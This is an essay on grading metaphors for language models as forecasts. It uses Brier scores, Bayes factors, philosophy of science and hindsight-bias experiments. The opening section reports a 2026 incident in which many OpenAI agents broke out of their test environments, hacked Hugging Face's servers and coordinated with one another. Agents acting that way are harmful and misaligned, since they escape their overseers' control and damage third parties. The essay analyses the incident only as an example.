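# Scoring metaphors for language models as forecasts when their users reinterpret them afterwards

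## The metaphors, and what it means to score a forecast

Large language models are computer programs that produce text. Since they drew wide attention around 2020, people have explained them by comparison, and three comparisons have lasted: phone autocomplete, a parrot, and a simulator. All three began as descriptions, but in later arguments their users have also treated them as forecasts. When a model does something surprising or fails at something easy, somebody writes that the comparison had implied it all along. Checking such a claim requires a record of what the person expected before the result, and few users of these metaphors left one.

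A case from the summer of 2026 illustrates most of the difficulty. OpenAI was training and testing AI agents, which are language models equipped with software that lets them run commands and use other programs. Between May and July, many of these agents escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had told them to. The columnist Parmy Olson reported in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) that the attack involved more than 1,200 agents.

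Olson was objecting to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had written about the agents as if they were a people. He wrote that they formed a "civilization" and a "conspiracy", and that some of them "sacrificed" themselves for the swarm. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* draws the opposite lesson from the same events. Its author had argued in an earlier paper that AI agents are sophisticated instruments that cannot originate goals, and saw the hack as support for this because the agents broke their containment to serve an assigned goal more perfectly. In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, Henry Farrell, a professor of international affairs, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi instead describe the agents as role-players that act out stories from their training text. One agent that had apparently paused rejoined the attack after reading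 a "GO" from another agent, and Farrell and Shalizi interpreted the message as a cue that moved it onto a different narrative track.

The instrument view came with something close to a test. Its author had proposed that a system shows real agency if it can refuse a task on the basis of its own values or interests. During the hack, a minority of the agents refused and called the attack unethical. Some readers will count those refusals against the instrument view, while others will answer that the agents' words about ethics came from their training and express no values of their own. The test does not settle the disagreement, because it does not specify what would show that a value belongs to the agent. A metaphor that its users can reconcile with opposite results is an *elastic metaphor*.

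### Autocomplete, parrot, simulator

The autocomplete comparison likens a language model to the feature that suggests the next word as someone types a message. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience, used a well-known version of it in February 2023, just after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Within about a week of the product's announcement, the software developer Simon Willison's *Bing* (2023) listed its errors and stranger replies. The chatbot also declared its love to a New York Times columnist. *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, published in The Day, reported Marcus's advice to think of the chatbot as "autocomplete on steroids". The comparison plays down the chatbot's apparent feelings by treating them as more text from a program that continues text. In this case, Marcus made the comparison after the behaviour it explained.

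The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors coined "stochastic parrot" for a conference paper of March 2021. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as stitching together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, according to probabilities of how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning". The parrot stands for repetition without understanding, and "stochastic" for chance. The paper was well known before it was published. Bender's list of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, has entries from 3 December 2020, when reporters were covering Gebru's exit from Google and the paper's part in it.

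The pseudonymous writer Janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed the simulator comparison in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. It likens a language model to the laws of physics. The model carries forward any text, whatever characters are in it, just as the laws carry forward any starting situation, whatever objects are in it. The model need not share any goals the characters have. Farrell and Shalizi hold a similar view, and credit an article in *Nature* by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds on language models as role play. They also reject the older rival metaphor, writing that present agents are "far more than stochastic parrots".

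### What "language model" named in 2020 and what it names in 2026

These views are hard to compare partly because language models have changed. Bender and colleagues defined a language model as a program trained to predict a token (a character, a word or a string) from the text around it. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", after which a good model assigns a high probability to "deserved" and a very low one to "grapes". During training, a separate program compares the model's guess with the actual next word, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word more probable. Over a vast body of text, the model picks up grammar, style and a great deal of information. To write, it chooses a token according to its probabilities, adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

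A model with only this training is a *base model*. OpenAI's GPT-3 was one, and in early 2021 it was what the public meant by "large language model". MIT Technology Review's *Why GPT-3 is the best and worst of AI right now* (2021) had to define the term for its readers as an algorithm that learns from books and the internet to string words and phrases together.

Companies now add a second phase, *post-training*, which turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning system. They train it on conversations, instructions and the structure of computer programs. Human workers pick the best of several replies to the same prompt, and the company uses their choices to train the model further. The Yale Review concludes that ChatGPT and similar programs "are not simply language models". In an agent, as Farrell and Shalizi describe it, the model also issues instructions to ordinary software, receives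 the results as text and uses them in what it writes next. It can submit a mathematical proof to a proof checker, or try an exploit and learn whether it worked.

Anyone who grades the 2021 statement about language models has to decide whether it covers the agents of 2026, and the answer affects the grade. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) holds that the parrot phrase described models fresh from next-token training, when further tuning was in its infancy, and that today's systems are nothing like them. This has some merit, but the 2021 paper covered more than those models. Bender and colleagues counted every system with a text-prediction objective as a language model, from the word-counting programs of earlier decades to GPT-3, and they mentioned models later tuned for particular tasks. In a footnote they considered a language model inside a larger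 system that steers its output, and denied that steering amounts to an intention to communicate. Eryk Salvaggio's *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (2026) extended the phrase to agents, saying "The frame holds", and called an agentic system a "stochastic flock", a stack of parrots.

### The parts of a scorable forecast

Forecasters avoid this kind of dispute by fixing the terms beforehand. A forecast that others can score has five parts: a date, a named system or class of systems, an observable outcome, a probability, and a *resolution criterion*, the rule set in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. The date part includes both the day of writing and a deadline, because a forecast without a deadline can come true but never fail.

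Suppose somebody had written on 1 March 2026: "By 31 December 2026, OpenAI will state in a published report that agents running on its models entered another organisation's servers without permission. Probability: 20 per cent. Only OpenAI's own report counts; press stories do not." The forecast would have resolved as true in August, when OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack, and there would have been little to argue about, whatever the forecaster thought an agent was.

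The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, write *p* for the probability of "yes" in the forecast, and *o* for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if it was no. The score is (*p* − *o*)². Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who says 50 per cent every time gets 0.25. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for both answers and gives figures twice as large.)

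Take three questions whose answers turn out to be yes, no and no.

| | Question 1 (yes) | Question 2 (no) | Question 3 (no) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 70% | 20% | 10% | (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) / 3 ≈ 0.05 |
| Second forecaster | 20% | 10% | 10% | (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.22 |

The second forecaster favoured the correct outcome on two questions out of three, and was more confident than the first on one of them. But one bad miss brought the average score close to 0.25, which anyone can get by saying 50 per cent every time. Three questions are far too few to rank two people.

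The error is squared so that forecasters do best, on average, by announcing what they believe. A forecaster who believes that the chance of "yes" is *q*, and who announces *p*, can expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggeration and excessive caution both worsen the score on average.

The sentence "it is autocomplete" has no deadline, no probability and no rule for deciding whether it was right. "It" may mean GPT-3, the Bing chatbot or everything that anyone will ever build by training on text. "Autocomplete" describes how a system works rather than an outcome that an observer could look for. Adding a date does not help much. *GPT3 is Just Spicy Autocomplete* (2023) says that "now, in 2023", language models are basically just spicy autocomplete. But it also grants that people who see them as a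 gateway to general intelligence may be right, and warns that text generators are an existential threat to democracy, so it is hard to name a later development that would contradict the post.

People can get forecasts from the metaphor "it is autocomplete", but only by adding assumptions to it. One user reasons that a phone's autocomplete stops making sense within a sentence or two, so a similar program will not manage a break-in with many steps, and gives the March forecast a 2 per cent chance. A second user reasons that the training text contains many break-ins, that the program will therefore write the steps of one, and that with access to a command line it will carry them out. This user gives the forecast a 40 per cent chance. After OpenAI's report, the first user would score 0.96 and the second 0.36, though both started from the same metaphor.

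Without forecasts of this sort, people can easily find an event unsurprising once it has happened. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and the agents' posts caused a stir. Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher who saw people reading intention into things with "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations". The company blog post *The agents are real but the hype is not* compared the agents to a parrot that constantly says hello. Joelle Renstrom (2026), in *Moltbook wants you to believe its AI acts independently. It doesn’t*, put Moltbook among the things that "in hindsight shouldn’t surprise anyone, even if they weren’t on our bingo cards". The second half of her sentence is more useful to a grader, because a bingo card is a crude set of forecasts and she says this event was not on it.

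A *commitment* falls between a bare metaphor and a full forecast. It is a dated statement, made before the result, that names an outcome the metaphor's user expects or rules out. If it includes no probability, a grader can mark it right or wrong but cannot compute a Brier score.

### Metaphor, person and claim

We can score a metaphor, the person who uses it, or a particular claim someone draws from it. We treat these separately below because a result that counts against one often doesn't count against the others.

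Claims are the easiest to grade, but a single sentence often contains several. One sentence in the parrot paper states that a language model's text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. In *🎯🦜*, Salvaggio (2026), a sympathetic reader, goes through the passage line by line and treats these as three separate claims. He agrees with the first. He accepts the second with the qualification that a language model may have a model of its own closed world of language. He finds the third hardest to accept because an industry now uses human feedback to tune the text to an imagined reader. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues more generally that the parrot critique is refuted under some interpretations and valid under others because nobody defined it clearly.

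Much of a person's forecasting record may have nothing to do with their metaphor. Bender and colleagues also wrote that automatic captioning "likely may never be good enough" to replace captions by humans, which is a commitment of sorts, though hedged and without a deadline. If captioning software did become good enough, the miss would count against them, but it would be odd to count it against the parrot metaphor, since the idea of repetition without understanding doesn't settle how well a machine can transcribe speech. They also expected language models to reproduce and even amplify the biases in their training text. The parrot metaphor would lead one to expect this too, so a grader could reasonably count that forecast in both records.

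The parrot metaphor can be scored only indirectly, through claims that its users drew from it beforehand, and someone has to decide whose claims count. Bender, who has since said that the phrase is not a hypothesis, would presumably accept few of them. Salvaggio takes the parrot to be a system that produces fluent text with no informed intention and operates without accountability, and he allows that this may be narrower or more permissive than the original. A model could solve every existing mathematics problem without contradicting his version, but that result would contradict a reader who took "parrot" to mean that models only repeat what they have seen.

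## Why a metaphor can fit opposite results, and what that costs it

Two users of the autocomplete comparison can give the same break-in a 2 per cent and a 40 per cent chance because they disagree about how much of a phone keyboard's behaviour a large model shares. The British philosopher Mary Hesse developed terms for this kind of disagreement in the 1960s. Her best-known example compares the molecules of a gas to billiard balls. Both move and collide, and Hesse called such shared properties the *positive analogy*. Billiard balls have colours and molecules do not, so colour belongs to the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* contains the properties that scientists cannot yet place in either group.

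Hesse thought the neutral analogy was the useful part. Physicists knew a great deal about colliding balls, so they could guess that gases would behave the same way and then check. *The Technology of Analogical Models* attributes the creative role she gave models in science to these neutral properties. The article examines the analogies in the economist Irving Fisher's 1911 book on money and argues that the negative properties deserve more attention than Hesse gave them.

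A phone keyboard and GPT-3 both learned from text, and both assign probabilities to what comes next. But the keyboard uses only a few words of context and waits for a person to accept its suggestion, while GPT-3 was far larger, used more than a thousand words of context and wrote whole pages unaided. Much else was neutral in 2021, because nobody knew whether a program like GPT-3 could keep an argument consistent over ten pages, multiply long numbers or carry out a plan with many steps. Anyone who wanted a forecast of these abilities had to guess.

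Once the result is in, a user can count the property as either a similarity or a difference between the model and the thing it is compared to, whichever fits. If a model described as autocomplete gets a long multiplication wrong, the user can say that autocomplete makes such errors. If the model gets it right, the user can attribute the success to its size, which was already a known difference from ordinary autocomplete.

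Hesse allowed people to carry a property over from the familiar case only if it depends there on properties that both things share. Phone autocomplete becomes incoherent within a sentence or two largely because it is small and uses only a few words of context, and a large model has neither limitation. So by Hesse's standard, the argument that a large model would fail at a break-in because phone autocomplete becomes incoherent was weak before anyone saw the result.

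### No manual for metaphors

The American philosopher Donald Davidson would have told the grader to stop looking for the metaphor's prediction. In *What Metaphors Mean*, Davidson (1978) argued that metaphors mean what their words literally mean, "and nothing more", so they have no second, figurative meaning.

One of his examples is a critic's remark that Tolstoy was "a great moralizing infant". If "infant" here has an extended meaning that covers both ordinary infants and the adult Tolstoy, then Tolstoy simply is an infant in that sense, and the metaphor has disappeared. The word is not ambiguous either, since readers seldom hesitate over whether the critic meant a baby.

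Davidson also considered what happens when metaphors die. "He was burned up" once made people picture smoke coming out of someone's ears, and now it just means he was very angry. If the living metaphor had a hidden meaning, the dead one should have kept it, but it hasn't. He concluded that a metaphor makes people notice a likeness. What they notice depends partly on them, and there is "no manual" for interpreting a metaphor.

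If he was right, "stochastic parrot" contained no prediction in 2021 that anyone can now look up. Taken literally, "a language model is a parrot" was false from the start, while "a language model is like a parrot" was true only because almost anything is like a parrot in some respect. A new model could not make either sentence more or less true.

Davidson granted that a metaphor has a point and that people can bring it out in further words. Those words are the claims a grader can score. Davidson may also have softened his view, as the philosopher Elisabeth Camp reads a later paper of his as moving towards an account based on what the speaker means. On that account, the grader should ask what a particular person meant on a particular day, and would still need a dated text to find out.

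### Where to put the blame

Even if a user spells out the metaphor as "A language model cannot carry out a plan with many steps," that sentence implies nothing about a particular test without extra premises. The system in the test has to be a language model in the intended sense, the task has to require a plan, and the model must not have seen the solution in training. Each of these is an *auxiliary assumption*, a premise that must be added to a metaphor or theory to derive a prediction from it.

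If a set of premises implies a result and the result does not occur, at least one premise is false. As John Worrall explains in *Theory Change in Science*, logic alone does not determine which one, so the false premise need not be the central theory. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics early in the twentieth century, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it to the whole of a person's beliefs.

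If a language model carries out the plan, a user of the metaphor can explain the success away in several ways. They can say that the system was an agent with added software, so it was not really a language model, or that the training text contained the plan, so the model only had to repeat it. People who think highly of the models can explain away failures just as freely.

Readers of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten used that freedom when they discussed an Apple-sponsored paper on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. One commenter argued that the models failed because of a length limit and not because of their reasoning, since 20 disks take over a million moves, more than the models had room to write down.

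The same commenter then went back to the paper and added, as a correction, that the models usually just made a mistake, often within the first 100 moves. Another commenter replied that all of them had failed by eight disks, which take only 255 moves, even after the researchers gave them the method. The length limit may explain the failures at 20 disks, but it doesn't explain an error in the first 100 moves. The commenter could find that out because the excuse was specific enough to check.

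### From the training objective to a limit on ability

Unlike "parrot," "autocomplete" is close to literally true, because engineers train a base model to predict the next token. A speaker may therefore use the word to describe how engineers train a model while the audience hears a limit on what the model can do, and this shift is easy to miss.

In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models produce writing "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word. Kelsey Piper, replying in The Argument in 2026, complained that he kept promoting the article as a rebuttal to the claim that AI would soon transform employment. If so, he was using a description of how a program picks words to support a forecast about jobs. Piper calls such claims "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's phrase for statements about climate change that are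 seldom technically false but mislead most readers.

To show what prediction alone produces, Piper installed the base version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on her laptop. She typed "who was the president in 1880", and the model continued the sentence with invented history about a president who resigned under fire. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it treated the instruction as more text to continue and wrote about a Mrs Taylor and some old documents. Current assistants attempt the poem, and Piper credits later training with almost all the intelligent behaviour people see in them.

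Her demonstration does not establish that last claim. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, as she half admits when she calls it a very weak text predictor, so her comparison mixes the effect of later training with the effect of size. Her stronger argument is that a current model, when asked, will write grammatical English that is very surprising in its context. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model can only produce the most likely continuation.

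One of Piper's commenters answered that Harper was right. The commenter wrote that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, that later training only shifts the distribution of their predictions, and that almost all of their information is already in the base model. Alexander summarises other commenters as saying that later training merely adds layers to a machine that runs on next-token prediction.

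The commenter's statement correctly describes how assistants produce text, but it fits far more than language models. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of any whole text equals the chance of its first token, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on to the end. So for anything that produces text, including a faultless mathematician, some set of next-token probabilities would yield the same texts equally often. The commenter has protected the statement from being wrong by letting it apply to systems of any ability, but as a result it can't be used to predict what a system will fail to do.

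In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander argues that the "just a predictor" view confuses the process that shapes a system with what the system then does. Evolution shaped humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person working out a sum is not thinking about either. The brain is a closer parallel to language models, since many neuroscientists think it learns by predicting its next sensory input. Children learn addition partly because it lets them predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", and they end up able to add.

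He gives an example from inside a model. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how Claude determines where to break a line of text. A line break is a token, so this is plain next-token prediction. They found that the model represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on a helix-like curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating one curve against another. A table of which words usually follow which would have no such structure.

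The example shows that training on prediction can produce other kinds of machinery, but not how capable that machinery is. One of Alexander's readers made the same point, commenting that such systems might never become intelligent, but that "it's just a next token predictor" has no bearing on the question. The comparison with evolution can also fit opposite results. Someone who accepts it could expect a model to solve a hard problem, because prediction builds real skills, or to fail at an easy one, because the model's training history differs from ours.

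Piper offers a more useful replacement. She writes that for almost all tasks on a computer, people will predict Claude's behaviour best by assuming it will do what a very smart, very motivated human would do. One reader called this hyperbolic and objected that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could not really operate software with a graphical interface. "Almost all" lets Piper treat some failures as exceptions, but at least a test could settle their disagreement.

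### Whether prediction counts for more than a fit found afterwards

A user who waits for the result and then picks a reading that suits it is practicing *accommodation*, fitting an account to a known result rather than predicting it. Most people feel that accommodation deserves less credit than prediction, and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether they are right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) begins its history with William Whewell, who held that a theory that correctly predicted a surprising result could not have done so by chance, and so had to be true. John Stuart Mill replied that successful predictions were well suited to impress "the ignorant vulgar", but that it was strange for scientific thinkers to make much of them. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* lists Leibniz, Huygens, Peirce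 and Kuhn among the supporters of prediction, and Mill and John Maynard Keynes among its opponents.

Karl Popper's complaint about Marx's theory of history and Freudian psychoanalysis also applies to elastic metaphors. He thought followers of these theories could explain any outcome or its opposite, because they adjusted the explanation afterwards. He admired Einstein's theory of relativity because its predictions about what astronomers would see could have turned out wrong. He considered a repair to a theory *ad hoc* if it dealt with one difficulty and had no other testable consequences.

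Imre Lakatos thought Popper's picture was too simple, since scientists often keep a theory through many failed predictions. He described a research programme as a hard core of claims that its supporters never give up, surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they change as needed. Changes to the belt are progressive if each new version predicts a fact nobody expected, and better still if the fact turns out to be real. If the changes only accommodate results that others have already found, the programme is degenerating. Salvaggio's extension of the parrot phrase to agents would be progressive if it led people to expect something new about groups of agents that they then observed.

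The date a fact was discovered is a poor guide to how strongly it supports a theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allowed. When Einstein's theory gave the correct figure, physicists still took this as strong support. Worrall's *Theory-Confirmation and History* (2006) therefore defines evidence as *use-novel* if people did not need it to build the theory, regardless of when they learned it.

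Worrall's example of the other case is a theory with a free parameter, a quantity that the general theory leaves open. Under the wave theory of light, light from a sodium lamp has some wavelength, but the theory doesn't fix its value. To find it, a physicist shines the light through two narrow slits and looks at the bright and dark fringes on a screen. If *d* is the distance between the slits, *D* the distance to the screen and *X* the distance from the central fringe to the next one, the wavelength is *dX*/√(*X*² + *D*²). For anyone who already accepts the wave theory, the measurement gives excellent support to the version of the theory with this wavelength. It gives no support to the wave theory itself, because a different value of *X* would have produced a different wavelength.

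Worrall finds the same structure in a defence of creationism. Fossils looked far older than the biblical date of creation, so Philip Gosse proposed that God had made the rocks with the fossils already in them. Creationists who accept this have good reason to believe that God put those particular shapes in those particular rocks, but the fossils don't give anyone a reason to become a creationist.

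Similarly, suppose a model succeeds at long multiplication, and a user who calls it autocomplete concludes that large autocompletes can multiply. For someone who already assumes the system is autocomplete, the success supports "an autocomplete that can multiply" over "an autocomplete that cannot". It does not change the case for calling the system autocomplete.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the trouble with accommodation, which means fitting a theory to results already known, to a statistical error called overfitting. Measurements contain random noise. A complicated enough curve can pass through every point on a graph, but it then follows the noise as well as the pattern and does badly on new points. Hitchcock and Sober propose that accommodation is a defective method only when the people using it fail to guard against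 this risk.

"Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting" describes two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory on the first part and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before building hers. If nobody knows what the two theories are, Penny's success is a reason to trust hers more, since an overfitted theory would probably have failed on the second part. If both theories can be inspected, a statistician can often check for overfitting directly. The Akaike information criterion, for example, takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. Once both theories have such scores, it makes no difference which scientist made predictions.

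### The case for logical fit alone

Keynes thought the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He observed that people who propose a theory before the evidence comes in usually have some other reason for believing it. That reason, together with the evidence, makes the theory more credible than a guess designed to fit. Proposing the theory early doesn't itself make it more credible, even if it began as a mere guess that turned out to match the evidence.

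Colin Howson backed this up with a case in which accommodation works. An urn contains black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws many tickets, putting each one back, and then proposes that the proportion in the urn is close to the proportion in the sample. That hypothesis came straight from the data, and the data support it strongly. In Deborah Mayo's simpler example, a teacher who calculates the average of her students' test scores has excellent evidence for the average she announces.

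These cases refute the extreme view that evidence never supports a theory built to fit it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, adds that on this view a well-supported theory would lose all its support if a scientist improved it to cover one more result, because the new version would have been built to fit all the results. Dellsén also doubts that prediction is better in itself, because it is mysterious why a hypothesis's origins should affect how well the evidence supports it. Most philosophers now hold the weaker view that prediction is a sign of something else worth having.

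Philosophers disagree about what a successful prediction is a sign of. Patrick Maher suggested that it is a sign of a reliable method. In his example, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the next will be heads. Another writes down 100 results in advance, and the first 99 come out as written. Almost everyone would trust the second person about the hundredth toss, because the probability of guessing 99 tosses by luck is (1/2)⁹⁹, and it is more likely that the person has some unknown method of foreseeing them. This is a reason to trust a person, so it applies more directly to someone who has predicted well using a metaphor than to the metaphor itself.

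Accommodation has its own advantage, which is the main focus of Dellsén's paper. Scientists who fitted their hypothesis to existing data had no motive to fake the data in its favour, while scientists who have made a public prediction do. Research on language models faces a risk milder than fraud, because a critic who announces that models will fail at a kind of task and then writes the test has a motive to make it unfair. Nobody can suspect a critic who reinterprets somebody else's result of having made the test unfair.

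The case for logical fit holds for the urn and the average, but an elastic metaphor is different. The sample from the urn leaves only a narrow range of proportions credible, and a different sample would have pointed to a different range. Both the urn model and the rule for reading the sample were fixed beforehand, but nobody has fixed a rule for deriving an expected result from the autocomplete metaphor. Votsis, in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, quotes Worrall's warning that if having the right consequences were the only test, evidence could never favour one core idea over another, because people can build any core idea into a system that has those consequences.

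### When a new reading is legitimate

Some of the best science consists of changing an auxiliary assumption after a failure. In the 1840s, the orbit of Uranus disagreed with Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and dropped the assumption that all the planets were known. They used the errors in the orbit to calculate the position of an unknown planet, which gave astronomers a place to look, and astronomers then found Neptune. Gosse's move had the same logical form, but it produced no prediction that anyone could check.

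A scientist can also reject the result if there is a reason to do so other than wanting to save the theory. During the solar eclipse of 1919, British expeditions measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight. Two sets of measurements agreed with Einstein, and a third did not. The astronomers set the third aside, arguing that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends the decision because the evidence about the mirror did not depend on whether Einstein was right. Robert Hudson argues that the reasons for doubting the third set were weaker than she supposes.

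In an equivalent case for language models, a model might pass an exam that someone who calls it a parrot had expected it to fail, and that person might reply that the training text contained the questions. The reply is fair if the person also predicts how the model will do on equally difficult questions written after its training ended. If the model's score falls sharply on those, the reply gains some support. If the score holds up and the person then says that the new questions must resemble old ones, without saying how close a resemblance counts, this is the kind of reinterpretation that Popper objected to.

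It is also fine for a user to change their mind about what the metaphor implies. The new reading applies from the day they state it and does not change the result of the earlier forecast.

### Four tasks and a coin

A small example with invented numbers shows how much elasticity lowers a metaphor's score as a forecast. In it, a language model attempts four tasks and passes or fails each one. A user with a rigid reading of "autocomplete" says beforehand that the model has a 0.9 chance of failing each task, independently of the others. The rival forecast is a coin flip, which gives a 0.5 chance of failure on each task.

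The *Bayes factor* compares two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the observed result under one by its probability under the other. If the model fails all four tasks, that result has probability 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 under the rigid reading and 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 under the coin, so the Bayes factor is about 10.5 in favour of the metaphor. If the model fails three particular tasks and passes the other, the probability under the rigid reading is 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729, while under the coin it is still 0.0625. The factor drops to about 1.17, which is almost no evidence. With two failures and two passes it is about 0.13, which favours the coin by nearly eight to one.

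An elastic user makes no forecast beforehand. After four failures, this user says that autocomplete was bound to fail and claims a probability of 0.9 for each failure. After four passes, the user says that the training text was full of such tasks and claims 0.9 for each pass. If the results are mixed, the user explains each failure and each pass separately, again at 0.9. The claimed probability of the four results together is therefore always 0.9⁴, or 0.6561.

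Four tasks have 16 possible outcomes, so the elastic user has in effect claimed a total probability of 16 × 0.6561, or about 10.5. Probabilities over all possible outcomes must add up to 1, so each claim has to be divided by 10.5. That leaves 0.0625 for every outcome, the same probability the coin gave. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and the result doesn't favor the elastic user's metaphor over the coin, though it would have favored the rigid user's by a factor of 10.5.

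Most people reinterpret their metaphors less freely than this. Suppose a user's metaphor allows only two readings, "fails all" and "passes all", and each gives its predicted result a probability of 0.9 on each of the four tasks. Each outcome gets its probability from whichever reading suits it better. The two uniform outcomes get 0.6561 each, the eight outcomes with a single exception get 0.0729 each, and the six outcomes with two passes and two failures get 0.0081 each. These add up to about 1.94, so each must be divided by that sum. Four failures then have a probability of about 0.34, and still favour the metaphor over the coin by a factor of about 5.4. But three failures and a pass now count slightly against it, with a factor of 0.6.

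Another user might rank the tasks by difficulty beforehand and predict that the model will pass the tasks up to some point in the ranking and fail the rest, without saying where that point is. That allows five readings, from "passes all" to "fails all".

| Readings allowed | Sum of the best probabilities | Four failures, after division | Bayes factor against the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fails all" | 1 | 0.656 | 10.5 |
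| "Fails all" or "passes all" | 1.94 | 0.338 | 5.4 |
| Passes the easier tasks, fails the harder ones | 3.95 | 0.166 | 2.7 |
| Any pattern | 10.5 | 0.0625 | 1 |

Statisticians call this method *normalised maximum likelihood*. Write *x* for the observed outcome and *r*(*x*) for the allowed reading that gives *x* its highest probability. The score of *x* is then

P(*x* | *r*(*x*)) / Σ P(*y* | *r*(*y*)),

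where the sum runs over every outcome *y* that could have occurred. The mathematician Yuri Shtarkov showed in the 1980s why the formula is a natural choice. Compare the score of each outcome with the probability from the reading that suits it best. Under this formula the score falls short by the same factor for every outcome, namely the sum in the second column of the table. Any other way of distributing a total probability of 1 must give some outcome less, and there the shortfall is worse.

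Keynes and Howson would lower the score by nearly the same amount, but for a different reason. They would say that a user with two equally credible readings should divide belief equally between them before the result. The average probability of four failures is then (0.6561 + 0.0001)/2, or about 0.33, and the Bayes factor is about 5.2 instead of 5.4. With 16 equally credible readings, the average is exactly 0.0625. So a grader can lower a metaphor's score for its flexibility without first settling whether prediction has any special virtue. The date of a reading matters because it shows which row of the table applies: a user who published "fails all" before the test had one reading, while a user who first said it afterwards may have had 16.

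The figures depend on the rival. A coin is easy to beat. A rival who gave failure a 0.7 chance on each task would have given four failures a probability of 0.2401, which cuts the rigid user's factor from 10.5 to about 2.7. The figures also assume that the tasks are independent. If all four test the same skill, so that a model which fails one fails them all, four failures give no more evidence than one, and the factor against the coin is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

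Normalised maximum likelihood requires complete lists of the possible outcomes and the allowed readings, and a probability for each outcome under each reading. It also treats natural and strained readings alike. For real metaphors, the list of readings is the hardest of these inputs to obtain. "Stochastic parrot" has at least seven readings, and few of its users ever said which they meant. Someone who lists the readings after the result is known may also overestimate how expected that result was (hindsight bias) and leave out readings that would have fitted a different one.

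## Experiments on hindsight and on loosely stated hypotheses

A grader who finds no dated text recording what a metaphor's user expected has to rely on the user's memory, or on a guess about what people could have foreseen. Psychologists have tested both kinds of judgement since the 1970s, and other researchers have studied how experts explain failed forecasts and how differently researchers test the same hypothesis. None of the studies below involved metaphors for language models, so they show that a risk exists but not how large it is for people who call the models parrots or autocomplete.

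### How an ending changes the story before it

In 1814 the British in India went to war with the Gurkhas of Nepal. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of the campaign that stopped before the end. One group gave probabilities for four possible endings. Four other groups read the same account plus a sentence stating that one of these endings had happened, which was false for three of the groups. They too had to judge, from the account, how probable each ending had been. Fischhoff published the results in 1975, and a health-care journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). The English-speaking students gave these average probabilities:

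| Ending | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this one had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated this with Hebrew-speaking students and with three other stories, about a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy patients. That gave 24 comparisons from 367 students. In all 24, students who had read a report of the ending thought it more probable, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading the report roughly doubled the odds they gave the ending, and had more effect when the ending had seemed unlikely.

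The students also rated each detail's relevance on a seven-point scale. One detail was that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students who read of a British victory rated its relevance at 5.78, while those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.11. After seeing a result, users of a metaphor can likewise change their minds about which of the metaphor's properties mattered.

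Raising the probability of an outcome after learning that it happened can be correct, because the outcome is evidence. Fischhoff imagined a judge who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four identical wars. If they win a fifth, the judge should put their chances in such wars somewhat above 50 per cent. In a second experiment, he therefore asked 80 students who had read an ending to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who had read no ending.

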